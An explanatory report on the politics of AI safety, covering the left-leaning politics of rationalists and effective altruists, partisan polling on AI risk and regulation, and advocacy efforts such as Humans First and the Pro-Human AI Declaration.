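People with unpopular views may also keep quiet. About 200 respondents to the 2022 survey of effective altruists declined to give their politics, and a fair number of them could be conservatives. Even if all of them were on the right, the left would still outnumber the right by more than seven to one.

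Survey averages also don't account for how much influence each respondent has. Scott Alexander counts once in a survey, but his views reach thousands of readers, and when he reviews a book by Hanania, they hear about Hanania. One respondent in 2014 gave their politics as "whatever it is that Scott is". Donors such as Moskovitz and Thiel would also each count as one respondent.

Frequent commenters similarly give a misleading impression of a blog's readers, on a smaller scale. In 2025, Alexander was surprised by his readers' survey answers about crime, because his comment section always seems to want harsher punishment. Of those surveyed, 86 percent wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66 percent wanted a month or less even for the tenth. The same gap between readers and commenters probably explains much of the old dispute over the Culture War Thread.

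### Did opposing "wokeness" make them look right-wing?

In 2025 members of LessWrong argued about whether the community had drifted to the right. One of them traced its origins to the internet atheists of the 2000s, who on this theory were united less by atheism than by unusual irritation when respectable opinion endorsed something obviously false. In 2008 they objected to creationism, and ten years later to the cruder slogans of social justice, such as the claim that IQ is a white supremacist fiction. According to the theory, this made people who had looked left-wing begin to look right-wing without changing their votes.

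Others doubted that anything had shifted. One pointed out that the share of liberals in the site's surveys had stayed about the same, and guessed that fewer American rationalists vote Republican now than before Trump. The table supports the first point, and the 7 percent approval of Trump among Alexander's readers gives some support to the second. The theory holds up well as an account of party loyalty.

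Members who thought the community had shifted to the right pointed to what people wrote about. They cited more links to Hanania and similar writers, more sympathy for campaigns to raise birth rates, and silence when the pressure on speech came from the right. One had seen posts on LessWrong worrying about cancellation by the left, but none about the Trump administration's harassment of organisations that had worked with the Biden administration. The usual answer is that rationalists live in liberal cities and work in liberal industries, so the left can threaten their friendships and jobs, while the right is a distant threat. That is believable, but it describes the sort of bias that LessWrong exists to correct. Readers who can't see how a writer votes will reasonably assume that someone who complains mostly about the left is on the right.

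The theory also can't explain the answers on human biodiversity, which date from 2014, before most Americans had heard the word "woke" used as an insult. Scorn for bad arguments about race can lead someone to defend IQ tests, but believing that the gaps between races are genetic is a further step. At least a quarter of those who answered had gone some way towards that belief.

### What would settle the matter

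Better data would not be hard to collect. LessWrong's administrators could survey a random sample of accounts instead of inviting volunteers, and follow up with those who don't reply. A useful questionnaire would split the question about race, asking separately whether average test scores differ between groups, whether genes contribute to the difference, and what, if anything, should follow for policy. The General Social Survey, the large national study used for the comparison with Alexander's readers, has long included a question on whether inborn ability explains racial inequality, so some of the wording and a national benchmark already exist. The benchmark would need adjusting because nearly nine in ten of Alexander's readers are men and half have a postgraduate degree. Male programmers with no interest in rationalism would be a fairer comparison.

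Finding out whether LessWrong converted people to neoreaction would require asking former neoreactionaries what they read first and what they believed at the time. Finding out whether talk about race drove people away would require reaching those who left. Researchers could match American campaign finance records, which list larger donors by name and employer, against the staff lists of AI safety organisations, although that would miss small donors and everyone outside the United States. Counting which opinions the most-read posts defend would help in judging which opinions are influential.

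Part of this work could start now because Alexander has the answers he withheld. In his report on the 2025 survey, he offers to consider requests for more complete data from people who explain why they want it.

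## How party loyalty shapes public views of AI risk

Most effective altruists and rationalists lean left, which gives Republicans who learn who has been warning about AI a reason to ignore the warnings. Right-wing commentators had been urging them to do so for some time before the Trump administration joined in September 2026. Polls show that Democratic voters are now more worried about AI than Republican voters, reversing the earlier pattern, but they don't show Republicans dismissing the danger. The reversal was well under way when only one or two Americans in a hundred could say what effective altruism is.

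### Democrats and Republicans change places

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who said they were more concerned. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
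|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats by 7 |

Concern about AI rose sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as millions of people tried ChatGPT, and by almost the same amount in both parties. Since then the national figure has hardly moved, because a 10-point rise among Democrats has offset a 10-point fall among Republicans. Concern went from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and dropped 14 points among conservative Republicans, while Pew found no significant change among moderates in either party.

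Republicans have become calmer about AI since 2023, but they are as pessimistic about its effect on jobs as they were in 2024. The share who feel equally concerned and excited rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2026, while the share who are more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9 to 10 percent. About 68 percent of Republicans think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, roughly the same as in 2024. Among Democrats, that share rose from 58 to 75 percent.

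Polarisation over AI, measured by the gap in worry between the parties, has fallen since 2021, when the gap was 14 points. But the more worried party has changed from Republicans, who usually oppose regulation, to Democrats, who usually favour it. Arguments over AI rules can therefore follow the same pattern as arguments over banks or pollution.

Opinions of AI companies have moved in the same direction. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 53 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

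### Questions about danger, speed and regulation

Pew's question measures people's general feelings about AI. Someone can be more concerned than excited because of AI's effect on homework or electricity bills and have no view about extinction, so it helps to look at pollsters who have asked more directly about danger.

In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI will threaten the future of humanity, and Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported the answers. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the September *Politico* poll by party. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers an AP-NORC poll from the same month, and ABC News'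 *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers an October poll.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | The government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
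| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | We should pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about three-quarters | about half |
| ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The Democratic percentage is higher in every row. The rows about humanity's survival have gaps of 7, 11 and 16 points, in date order, but their questions differ too much to show that the parties are diverging quickly. Someone who says that AI will threaten humanity's future may be thinking of mass unemployment or the loss of trust in photographs. Saying that AI poses "a high risk of human extinction" is a much stronger claim, and only a third of all adults agreed with it.

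The *Politico* poll shows how much the partisan gap depends on the level of risk being measured, because it asked the same 2,064 people about several levels over the same three days. In each camp, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. When those who saw a significant risk are added, the Democratic share is 9 points higher, and when those who saw a moderate risk are also added, it is 11 points higher. Support for a pause was 14 points higher among Democrats.

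Pollsters also define the parties differently. *Politico* sorted people by how they voted in 2024, Pew groups independents with the party they lean toward, and ABC reports independents separately. These choices matter most when a party's less committed supporters disagree with its core supporters, as they do on AI.

Annenberg, like Pew, has asked the same question more than once, though only over a few months. In February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. By the summer, those figures had risen by 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. Changes that small could be chance, but they give no sign that the gap between the parties was widening.

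Eichen and colleagues also found that party made no significant difference to support for regulation once they adjusted for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. This is weaker evidence against a partisan divide than it seems, because party and ideology are so closely linked in America that adjusting for one removes much of the effect of the other.

### Where voters agree and where they part

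Majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, according to AP-NORC. About 8 in 10 adults called each goal extremely or very important. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. Most Democrats (68 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) also saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions.

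Voters haven't taken sides between AI ethics and AI safety. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how far they agreed with various statements, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for concern about bias and privacy and 1.2 for concern about severe danger, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Agreement with speeding up AI development averaged −0.3. But agreement with the statements about risk was lowest among Republicans and highest among Democrats, with independents in between.

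The agreement breaks down when the question includes a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in the *Politico* poll, many people who see serious risks, especially Trump voters, also want to keep America's lead over other countries. Among Trump voters, 61 percent saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, but only 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue.

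Pollsters can raise or lower support for caution on AI by changing what caution would require. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach, which requires no specific action, while 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of China. In October 2026, CNBC's pollsters asked about pausing advanced AI until Congress passes safety rules. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52 percent supported the pause and 32 percent preferred to carry on so as not to fall behind China. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 27 percent wanted a pause and nearly 55 percent preferred to let companies continue while Congress prepares rules, so most of them still expected some rules.

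Concern about China may explain part of the party gap, apart from the culture war. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll put more weight than Democrats on competing with China and on economic growth, and someone with those priorities can take the risk of extinction seriously and still oppose a pause in AI development. But Trump makes the same argument about China, so we can't tell from a poll how many of his voters reached it on their own.

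The widest partisan gap in the ABC poll was over economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk of AI's growth. Ten months earlier, Fox News had found "rare bipartisan agreement", with more than 4 in 10 in each party expecting AI to widen the income gap. The parties may have moved apart in between, or asking about a "high risk" may draw more partisan answers than asking about an "increase". Either way, Americans were divided by party over inequality long before AI, so it isn't surprising that an AI question about inequality splits them.

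Outside America the left-right divide looks weaker. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 points more often than the reverse, and left and right chose alike. But that comparison pools all seven countries, including China and India, so left and right could still differ among the 2,012 Americans.

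Few voters care enough about AI to defend their opinion of it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Voters haven't settled on which party to trust with AI. A Fox News poll in April put the Democrats ahead by 51 percent to 46, within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Voters have strong fears about AI but give it low priority, and neither party has a clear lead on it, so leaders have plenty of room to change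 people's minds.

### Elite cues and the climate precedent

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many adopt the opinion of a politician or commentator they trust. Political scientists call these signals from public figures elite cues. Cues can also have the opposite effect, because people may turn against something when a leader they dislike embraces it. Cues matter most when an issue is new and voters have no settled opinion.

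Climate change is the best-studied precedent. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views on global warming, then moved apart for two decades. The sociologist Robert Brulle and two colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to find out what made American concern rise and fall. Extreme weather had no effect, and new scientific information had very little. What politicians said and did had one of the largest effects, as did the state of the economy. The study examined concern in the country as a whole, not the gap between the parties, but it gives reason to doubt that better evidence about AI will settle the politics of it.

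In 2024, Americans were much less divided by party over AI risk than over climate change. That summer, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey asked 4,890 American adults how important various causes were. Democrats gave climate change an average of 8.7 and Republicans gave it 5.8, whereas both parties gave cancer research about 9. The gap between the parties on AI risk was more like the one on cancer research. When Trump compared AI warnings to the climate "hoax" two years later, he was inviting his voters to treat an issue on which they mostly agreed with Democrats as a partisan one.

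That comparison came too late to explain the swap in Pew's figures. Scribner dates the administration's turn against effective altruism to the week of 15 September 2026, and Pew found Democrats ahead in June. The September campaign may have widened the gap since, but no pollster has yet published results for the same question asked before and after it.

Earlier cues fit the timing better, at least for Democrats. Their concern didn't change between 2023 and 2024, then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years, after Trump had returned to office and made fast AI development his cause, with technology executives around him. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that Americans are dividing over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy". Liberal Democrats who dislike the men in charge of AI have a reason to worry about it even if they have no opinion on superintelligence.

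The Republican half of the swap is harder to attribute to Trump. Republican concern fell by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and by 5 more the following year. It fell by only 1 point between 2025 and 2026, when the administration attacked "doomers" and fought Anthropic in court. If its attacks had been driving Republican opinion, we would expect a bigger drop then. Investors such as Andreessen were already campaigning for AI in 2023, but it's doubtful that many ordinary Republicans were listening to them.

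Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in the Harris rankings that Axios published in May 2026, although Trump's attack on the company that February and its links to effective altruism should have hurt it among Republicans. OpenAI's reputation differed by 12 points. Republican voters either had not heard about the attack or did not care. Conservatives were also getting mixed messages, since Bannon and Hawley were warning about AI while Trump was promoting it. Even in September, Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, told its readers that both sides of politics "have the same fear".

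The swap could have other causes. Axios points out that young people lean Democratic and worry more about entry-level jobs. Some Americans may also have changed party but kept their views on AI, which would shift both parties' averages without anyone changing their mind. Pew's published figures can't separate these explanations.

Beliefs about the economy may matter too. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Respondents fell into four groups based on what they thought AI would do to prices, products and jobs. People who expected AI to replace workers wanted policies that would slow it down, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs already tended to line up with party, which would make it easier for a politician to turn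 AI into a party issue.

Politicians were less divided at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. They found support in both parties, partly because neither had yet decided what the issue was about. They name four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedies they propose, who speaks for the cause, and which existing policy field it ends up in. Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators replied, so the survey is weak evidence, but the list helps explain the polls. The parties mostly agree on national security, which covers hacking, but have long fought over inequality.

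Jacobson and colleagues argue that academics whom both parties find credible can hold a coalition together, while advocates with a partisan reputation can provoke the other side. This bears on whether rationalists and effective altruists are good advocates for AI safety. Even academics are less effective in this role than they were. In an October 2025 survey, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was "not a polarized issue", but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from scientists, so a politician who wants Republicans to discount these warnings can appeal to existing distrust.

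### How many Americans had heard of effective altruism

A bad reputation can only put off people who know about it, and few Americans seem to know much about effective altruism. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, and 12 percent said they had heard of it. But 8 percent in the same project had said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. So the researchers asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. By a generous standard, 1 to 2 percent could. Fewer than 1 percent met a strict standard, which required a clear reference to the movement's core ideas or to its well-known figures and scandals.

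The movement's institutions and thinkers were just as obscure. Only 6 percent had heard of GiveWell and 4 percent of Open Philanthropy, against 63 percent for Doctors Without Borders. About as many people recognised MacAskill or Bostrom as recognised an invented name. Fewer people recognised longtermism, which Gebru and Torres consider very influential, than "Globally Neutral Advocacy". The best-known person with strong ties to the movement was Bankman-Fried. Twenty percent had heard of him, though most of them evidently couldn't have said what he believed in.

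These figures limit how far the communities' reputation can have moved public opinion directly. Even if everyone who could explain effective altruism had changed their mind about AI because of it, all in the same direction, the national figure would have moved by at most 2 points. By comparison, Democrats' concern rose by 10 points in three years and liberal Democrats' by 18.

Among people who knew of the movement, 65 to 70 percent had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 percent had a negative one. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement about a point lower than those who hadn't. Because so few people knew of it, these percentages come from roughly a hundred people or fewer.

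The researchers also described effective altruism in a few sentences to people who had never heard of it. The description mentioned charity, poverty, factory farming and AI, and 67 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans responded positively, down from 73 and 59 percent in the summer of 2024. So Republicans were cooler towards the idea before the White House criticised it, though only 10 percent were hostile. The description was friendly, which is unsurprising because the researchers belong to the movement. Republicans who first hear of effective altruism as a "wacky cult", a phrase AFP attributed to the *New York Post*, will hear a quite different description.

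More Americans have probably encountered effective altruism that way since September 2026, but there are no newer figures on awareness. Before then, the communities' reputation could have affected mass opinion only indirectly, through journalists, congressional staff and officials who knew who the effective altruists were. A voter who has never heard of the movement can still hear from the president that AI warnings are a hoax. The movement therefore matters less to public opinion than its enemies or its members tend to assume. Trump's allies had reasons to oppose a slowdown, and if effective altruism hadn't existed, they could have attacked environmentalists or Democratic donors instead.

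### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Polls can't show whether people discount a warning because of who gives it. To test that, researchers have to keep the words the same and vary the speaker. No published experiment seems to have done this with the effective altruist or rationalist label, so nobody knows how much either label makes people discount an AI warning. The closest existing experiments test parts of the question.

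*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT is worse at correcting people's mistaken beliefs after a hint that it is biased against their party. Some participants first read a short message implying this bias, while others read a neutral message. ChatGPT corrected the first group's beliefs 28 percent less, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful with everyone. That is a substantial reduction from a short message, but most of the persuasive effect remained. People may respond differently to a scientist or a campaigner than to a chatbot.

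A late 2024 experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy instead left the parties out. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 11,418 participants a fictitious political statement about AI and jobs, not attributed to any real politician. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted the government to act by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had the most effect on people whose existing views they contradicted, so opinions drew closer together. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition.

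Taken with the ChatGPT result, this suggests that arguments about AI don't divide people much until someone links them to a party. This is tentative, because the experiments used different topics and speakers, and Battiston and colleagues' statements were about work rather than extinction.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group critical of the AI industry, surveyed almost 6,200 people for *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The Pope said that AI must serve the human good, Hawley called it a threat, and Andreessen said it might be among the best things people have ever made. Because the statements differed, the survey can't show whether voters were responding to the speaker or to what he said. It is more useful on policy, since it found that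 Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked some participants to think about their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organisations. It may show whether AI divides people more when they think of themselves as members of a group, but it didn't vary who was speaking.

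The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers would show everyone the same warning about losing control of AI and randomly attribute it to a computer scientist, a computer scientist described as an effective altruist, or that same effective altruist with a sentence added about what Trump's allies say of the movement. Most people wouldn't recognise the label, so it would probably have little effect on its own. If Republicans discounted the warning only when they also read the criticism, the cause would be the politicians' criticism rather than the label.

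## What the communities tried in politics and how it turned out

Researchers haven't tested whether the effective altruist label makes Republicans discount a warning about AI, so campaigners have had to guess. Since 2025 some of them have tried to keep AI safety out of party politics, while others have tried to win over conservatives. They have also brought parts of the left and right together against the AI companies, and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. These efforts have had some effect in Washington but haven't produced a federal law governing the most advanced AI.

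### Staying out of party politics

The case for political neutrality rests mostly on the example of climate change. Once the parties had split over global warming, each president could please his own voters by undoing his predecessor's policy, and the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. People who fear losing control of AI think a single lapse could be fatal, so rules that last only until the next election are of little use to them. Advocates of neutrality also cite gun control, which American officials treated mainly as crime prevention until activists took over the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention and made it about rights.

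AI safety campaigners take hope from the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the 1980s governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and neither American party made opposing the agreement a cause. The campaigners conclude that they should describe AI's dangers in terms any voter could accept, recruit experts from both parties, and neither join the AI ethics camp nor attack it. The comparison is a bit too comforting, because the chemical companies had substitutes to sell and helped design the solution, whereas a slowdown would only cost AI investors money.

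Neutrality seemed to work in July 2025. House Republicans had slipped a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's budget package. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes how the ban failed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress to object, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warned that the ban would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Unions, religious conservatives and left-wing Democrats also opposed the ban.

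The Republicans could have passed the ban without any Democratic votes, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it. Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. Senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That margin makes the victory look easier than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan campaign group, told Woolf that everyone knew by then that the ban lacked the votes, so senators who would have accepted it had no reason to lose in public. Until that night the outcome depended on a few Republicans. AI safety advocates' contribution is also hard to judge. The objections Woolf records are mostly about children, states' rights and the power of technology companies, and rarely about extinction. People who oppose a bill for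 different reasons can easily unite to block it, but they find it much harder to agree on what to pass instead.

The industry soon tried again, and on 26 August technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By November Trump was again pushing to stop states from regulating AI, as Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported, and the White House had to revise an executive order after his own supporters objected.

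By the summer of 2026, the ban had become part of a bargain. *The Flood*, by the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht, describes a draft bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and, in return, override many other state laws. The 99 to 1 vote had at least kept the states' laws available to bargain with. Leicht thinks the movement needs more money and organisations to influence fights like this one.

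### Making the case to conservatives

AI safety can't stay politically neutral without Republicans who care about it, and most people who work on it lean left. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, thought his colleagues were ignoring possible allies in the Republican Party, which controlled the White House and Congress. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. He posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

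Miller began with extinction but said that many people seem oddly unconcerned about it. So he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and AI companies got everything they wanted. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the secular values of the Bay Area. Machines would take every job, leaving husbands unable to provide for their families and everyone on welfare. Artificial lovers would put young people off marriage, and engineers would worship the machine as a god. He compared superintelligent AIs to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He wanted a worldwide halt to developing such AIs and a campaign to shame anyone who worked on them.

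A listener could accept nearly all of this without believing that AI will kill anybody. Miller said the talk went well, and Joe Allen interviewed him for *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. But Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member who had expected to like the talk, pointed out that Miller had named rationalists among those who had replaced religion with faith in superintelligence. Anyone who believed the talk would distrust many of the people who had worked hardest on the technical problem. Miller replied that laws and treaties would fail without moral stigma, and that many rationalists and effective altruists were naive about the companies using them.

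Sotala's objection has held up well. Miller told an audience full of administration staff that rationalists belonged to a "trendy millenarian cult", and conservatives who remembered that phrase were unlikely to put much trust in Yudkowsky. Miller didn't give the administration the idea, because Marc Andreessen had been calling AI's critics an apocalyptic cult since 2023.

### Humans First

Humans First took the same message to a much larger audience. Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for *War Room*, supplied much of the idea behind it. He thinks the doomers exaggerate, but he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. He objects to transhumanism on religious grounds, and told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind is among the most blasphemous things anyone could do. Gebru and Torres also trace the race for AGI to transhumanism,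 though they share few of Allen's other views.

According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, in 2025. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California, and the Center lent it money to start. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist and Trump supporter, led its conservative wing. She helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 but took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing.

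The group launched publicly in March with a tour of town halls, starting in Florida, where it supported a bill requiring children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. A reporter from Spitfire News went to a later meeting in a Manhattan church. More than fifty people came, most of them apparently liberal, and three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke while Allen sat at the back. When the reporter asked about funding, an organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group.

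Jordan Schachtel told the story differently that month in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* ("astroturf" means a fake grassroots movement). He reported that the website didn't mention the two founders, who hadn't advertised their jobs at the Center, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's funder, Coefficient Giving. Almost all the people on the group's Instagram account had worked for organisations close to effective altruism. Schachtel called Humans First a vehicle for censorship that the EA left had built to deceive conservatives. David Sacks repeated his charge that it was "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language".

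Schachtel was right about who founded the group, but there was little evidence for the censorship charge. Spitfire News made a better criticism of the Florida bill, that companies might have to check everyone's identity to keep children out. Schachtel also conceded that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration, might have reached their views on their own. He said the organisers "harvested" those views and didn't build them, a description that roughly fits political organisers in general.

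Kremer replied that she was not for sale. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had never taken money from Moskovitz, that he had given the Center nothing for several years, and that the group was independent by the time she joined. She said she had only recently learned what effective altruism was. All of that may be true, but in the summer she told Transformer that Humans First still hadn't repaid the Center's loan, and she wouldn't say how large it was. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, reported that Coefficient had granted the Center more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024.

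The Center has tried to keep its distance from effective altruism as well. Hendrycks has told reporters he is not an effective altruist, although he went through a careers programme that effective altruists run, and the Center took about $13 million from Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. He is entitled to reject the label, but doing so did not help Humans First, because critics were asking where the money came from.

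In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and the progressive staff began to set up their own organisation. Kremer said that left and right use different words and don't trust each other. In Transformer's view, the attacks had played a significant part in the split. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. The Dossier said it had been vindicated and described the two groups as fronts for the same donors.

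Trump's supporters did listen to the new version. In May, more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Officials were already considering stricter oversight, and Trump later signed a weaker order than the letter had asked for. Kremer still claimed the order as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. The letter probably helped officials who already wanted to act by making it harder to present testing as a left-wing cause.

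### Was it the secrecy or the label?

Schachtel combined the group's hidden founders and its ties to effective altruism in a single accusation, so it is hard to tell which did more damage. Some critics would have attacked any group that wanted to regulate AI. After the April split, they objected that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform. An employee of Targeted Victory, a consulting firm, then claimed, apparently wrongly, that the group's photographs of protesters were AI-generated. *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, in the Center's own AI Safety Newsletter, notes that the firm's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, also helps run Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes AI regulation. Another critic who works with Leading the Future attacked Kremer over the Capitol riot, an issue that had nothing to do with Moskovitz.

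Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, where Transformer's reporter found that the protesters knew little about the group beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, had received worried emails beforehand from progressives who thought the group might support white nationalism and immigration raids. She learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. The protest went ahead with more than 30 people, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke.

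Since so few voters know what effective altruism is, Humans First would have lost almost no public support by putting the Center's name on its website. The Manhattan organiser who answered the question directly seems to have suffered no harm from it. But people in Washington did know the label. The connection to effective altruism made Humans First a target, and its critics there treated the omission as proof that the group had something to hide.

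The Center doesn't seem to have learned much from this. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* describes Irreplaceable, a group that launched in late August 2026 to organise student walkouts. One of the group's strategists also works for the Center, and the group's website names no donors. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had told effective altruists that Irreplaceable came out of the Center, so the link was public, but not on the page where a student would look.

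### Left and right on one stage

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, tried to get left and right to work together without merging them into one organisation. In early January 2026 it gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. Participants reportedly didn't know who else was coming. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* describes the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute announced on 4 March.

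Bannon and Beck signed the declaration, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI companies from the AI ethics camp. The Future of Life Institute had invited technology executives to a similar conference in 2017, but this time it kept the industry out. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Excluding the industry removed one of the left's main objections to the 2023 warnings, which was that the people building AI had signed them.

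The institute then held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Nearly 300 people came to hear Bernie Sanders and then Bannon. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Sanders calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie". Both men attacked the power of technology executives. Bannon said that he and his allies were not doomers but wouldn't let the companies do whatever they wanted, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Religious leaders also took part, as did parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

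Sanders and Bannon disagreed completely about China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and expel all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A pause treaty would require the two governments to inspect each other's work, or at least to trust each other a little, and Bannon's plan would make that much harder. Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which he planned to introduce with Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, rather than with a Republican.

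The event made it harder to call AI safety a project of the left, and it made speaking about the issue somewhat less risky for politicians in both parties. But it didn't change the minds of the people who controlled Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said days earlier that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China overtake America. The House was instead preparing to vote on a bill about data centres and electricity costs.

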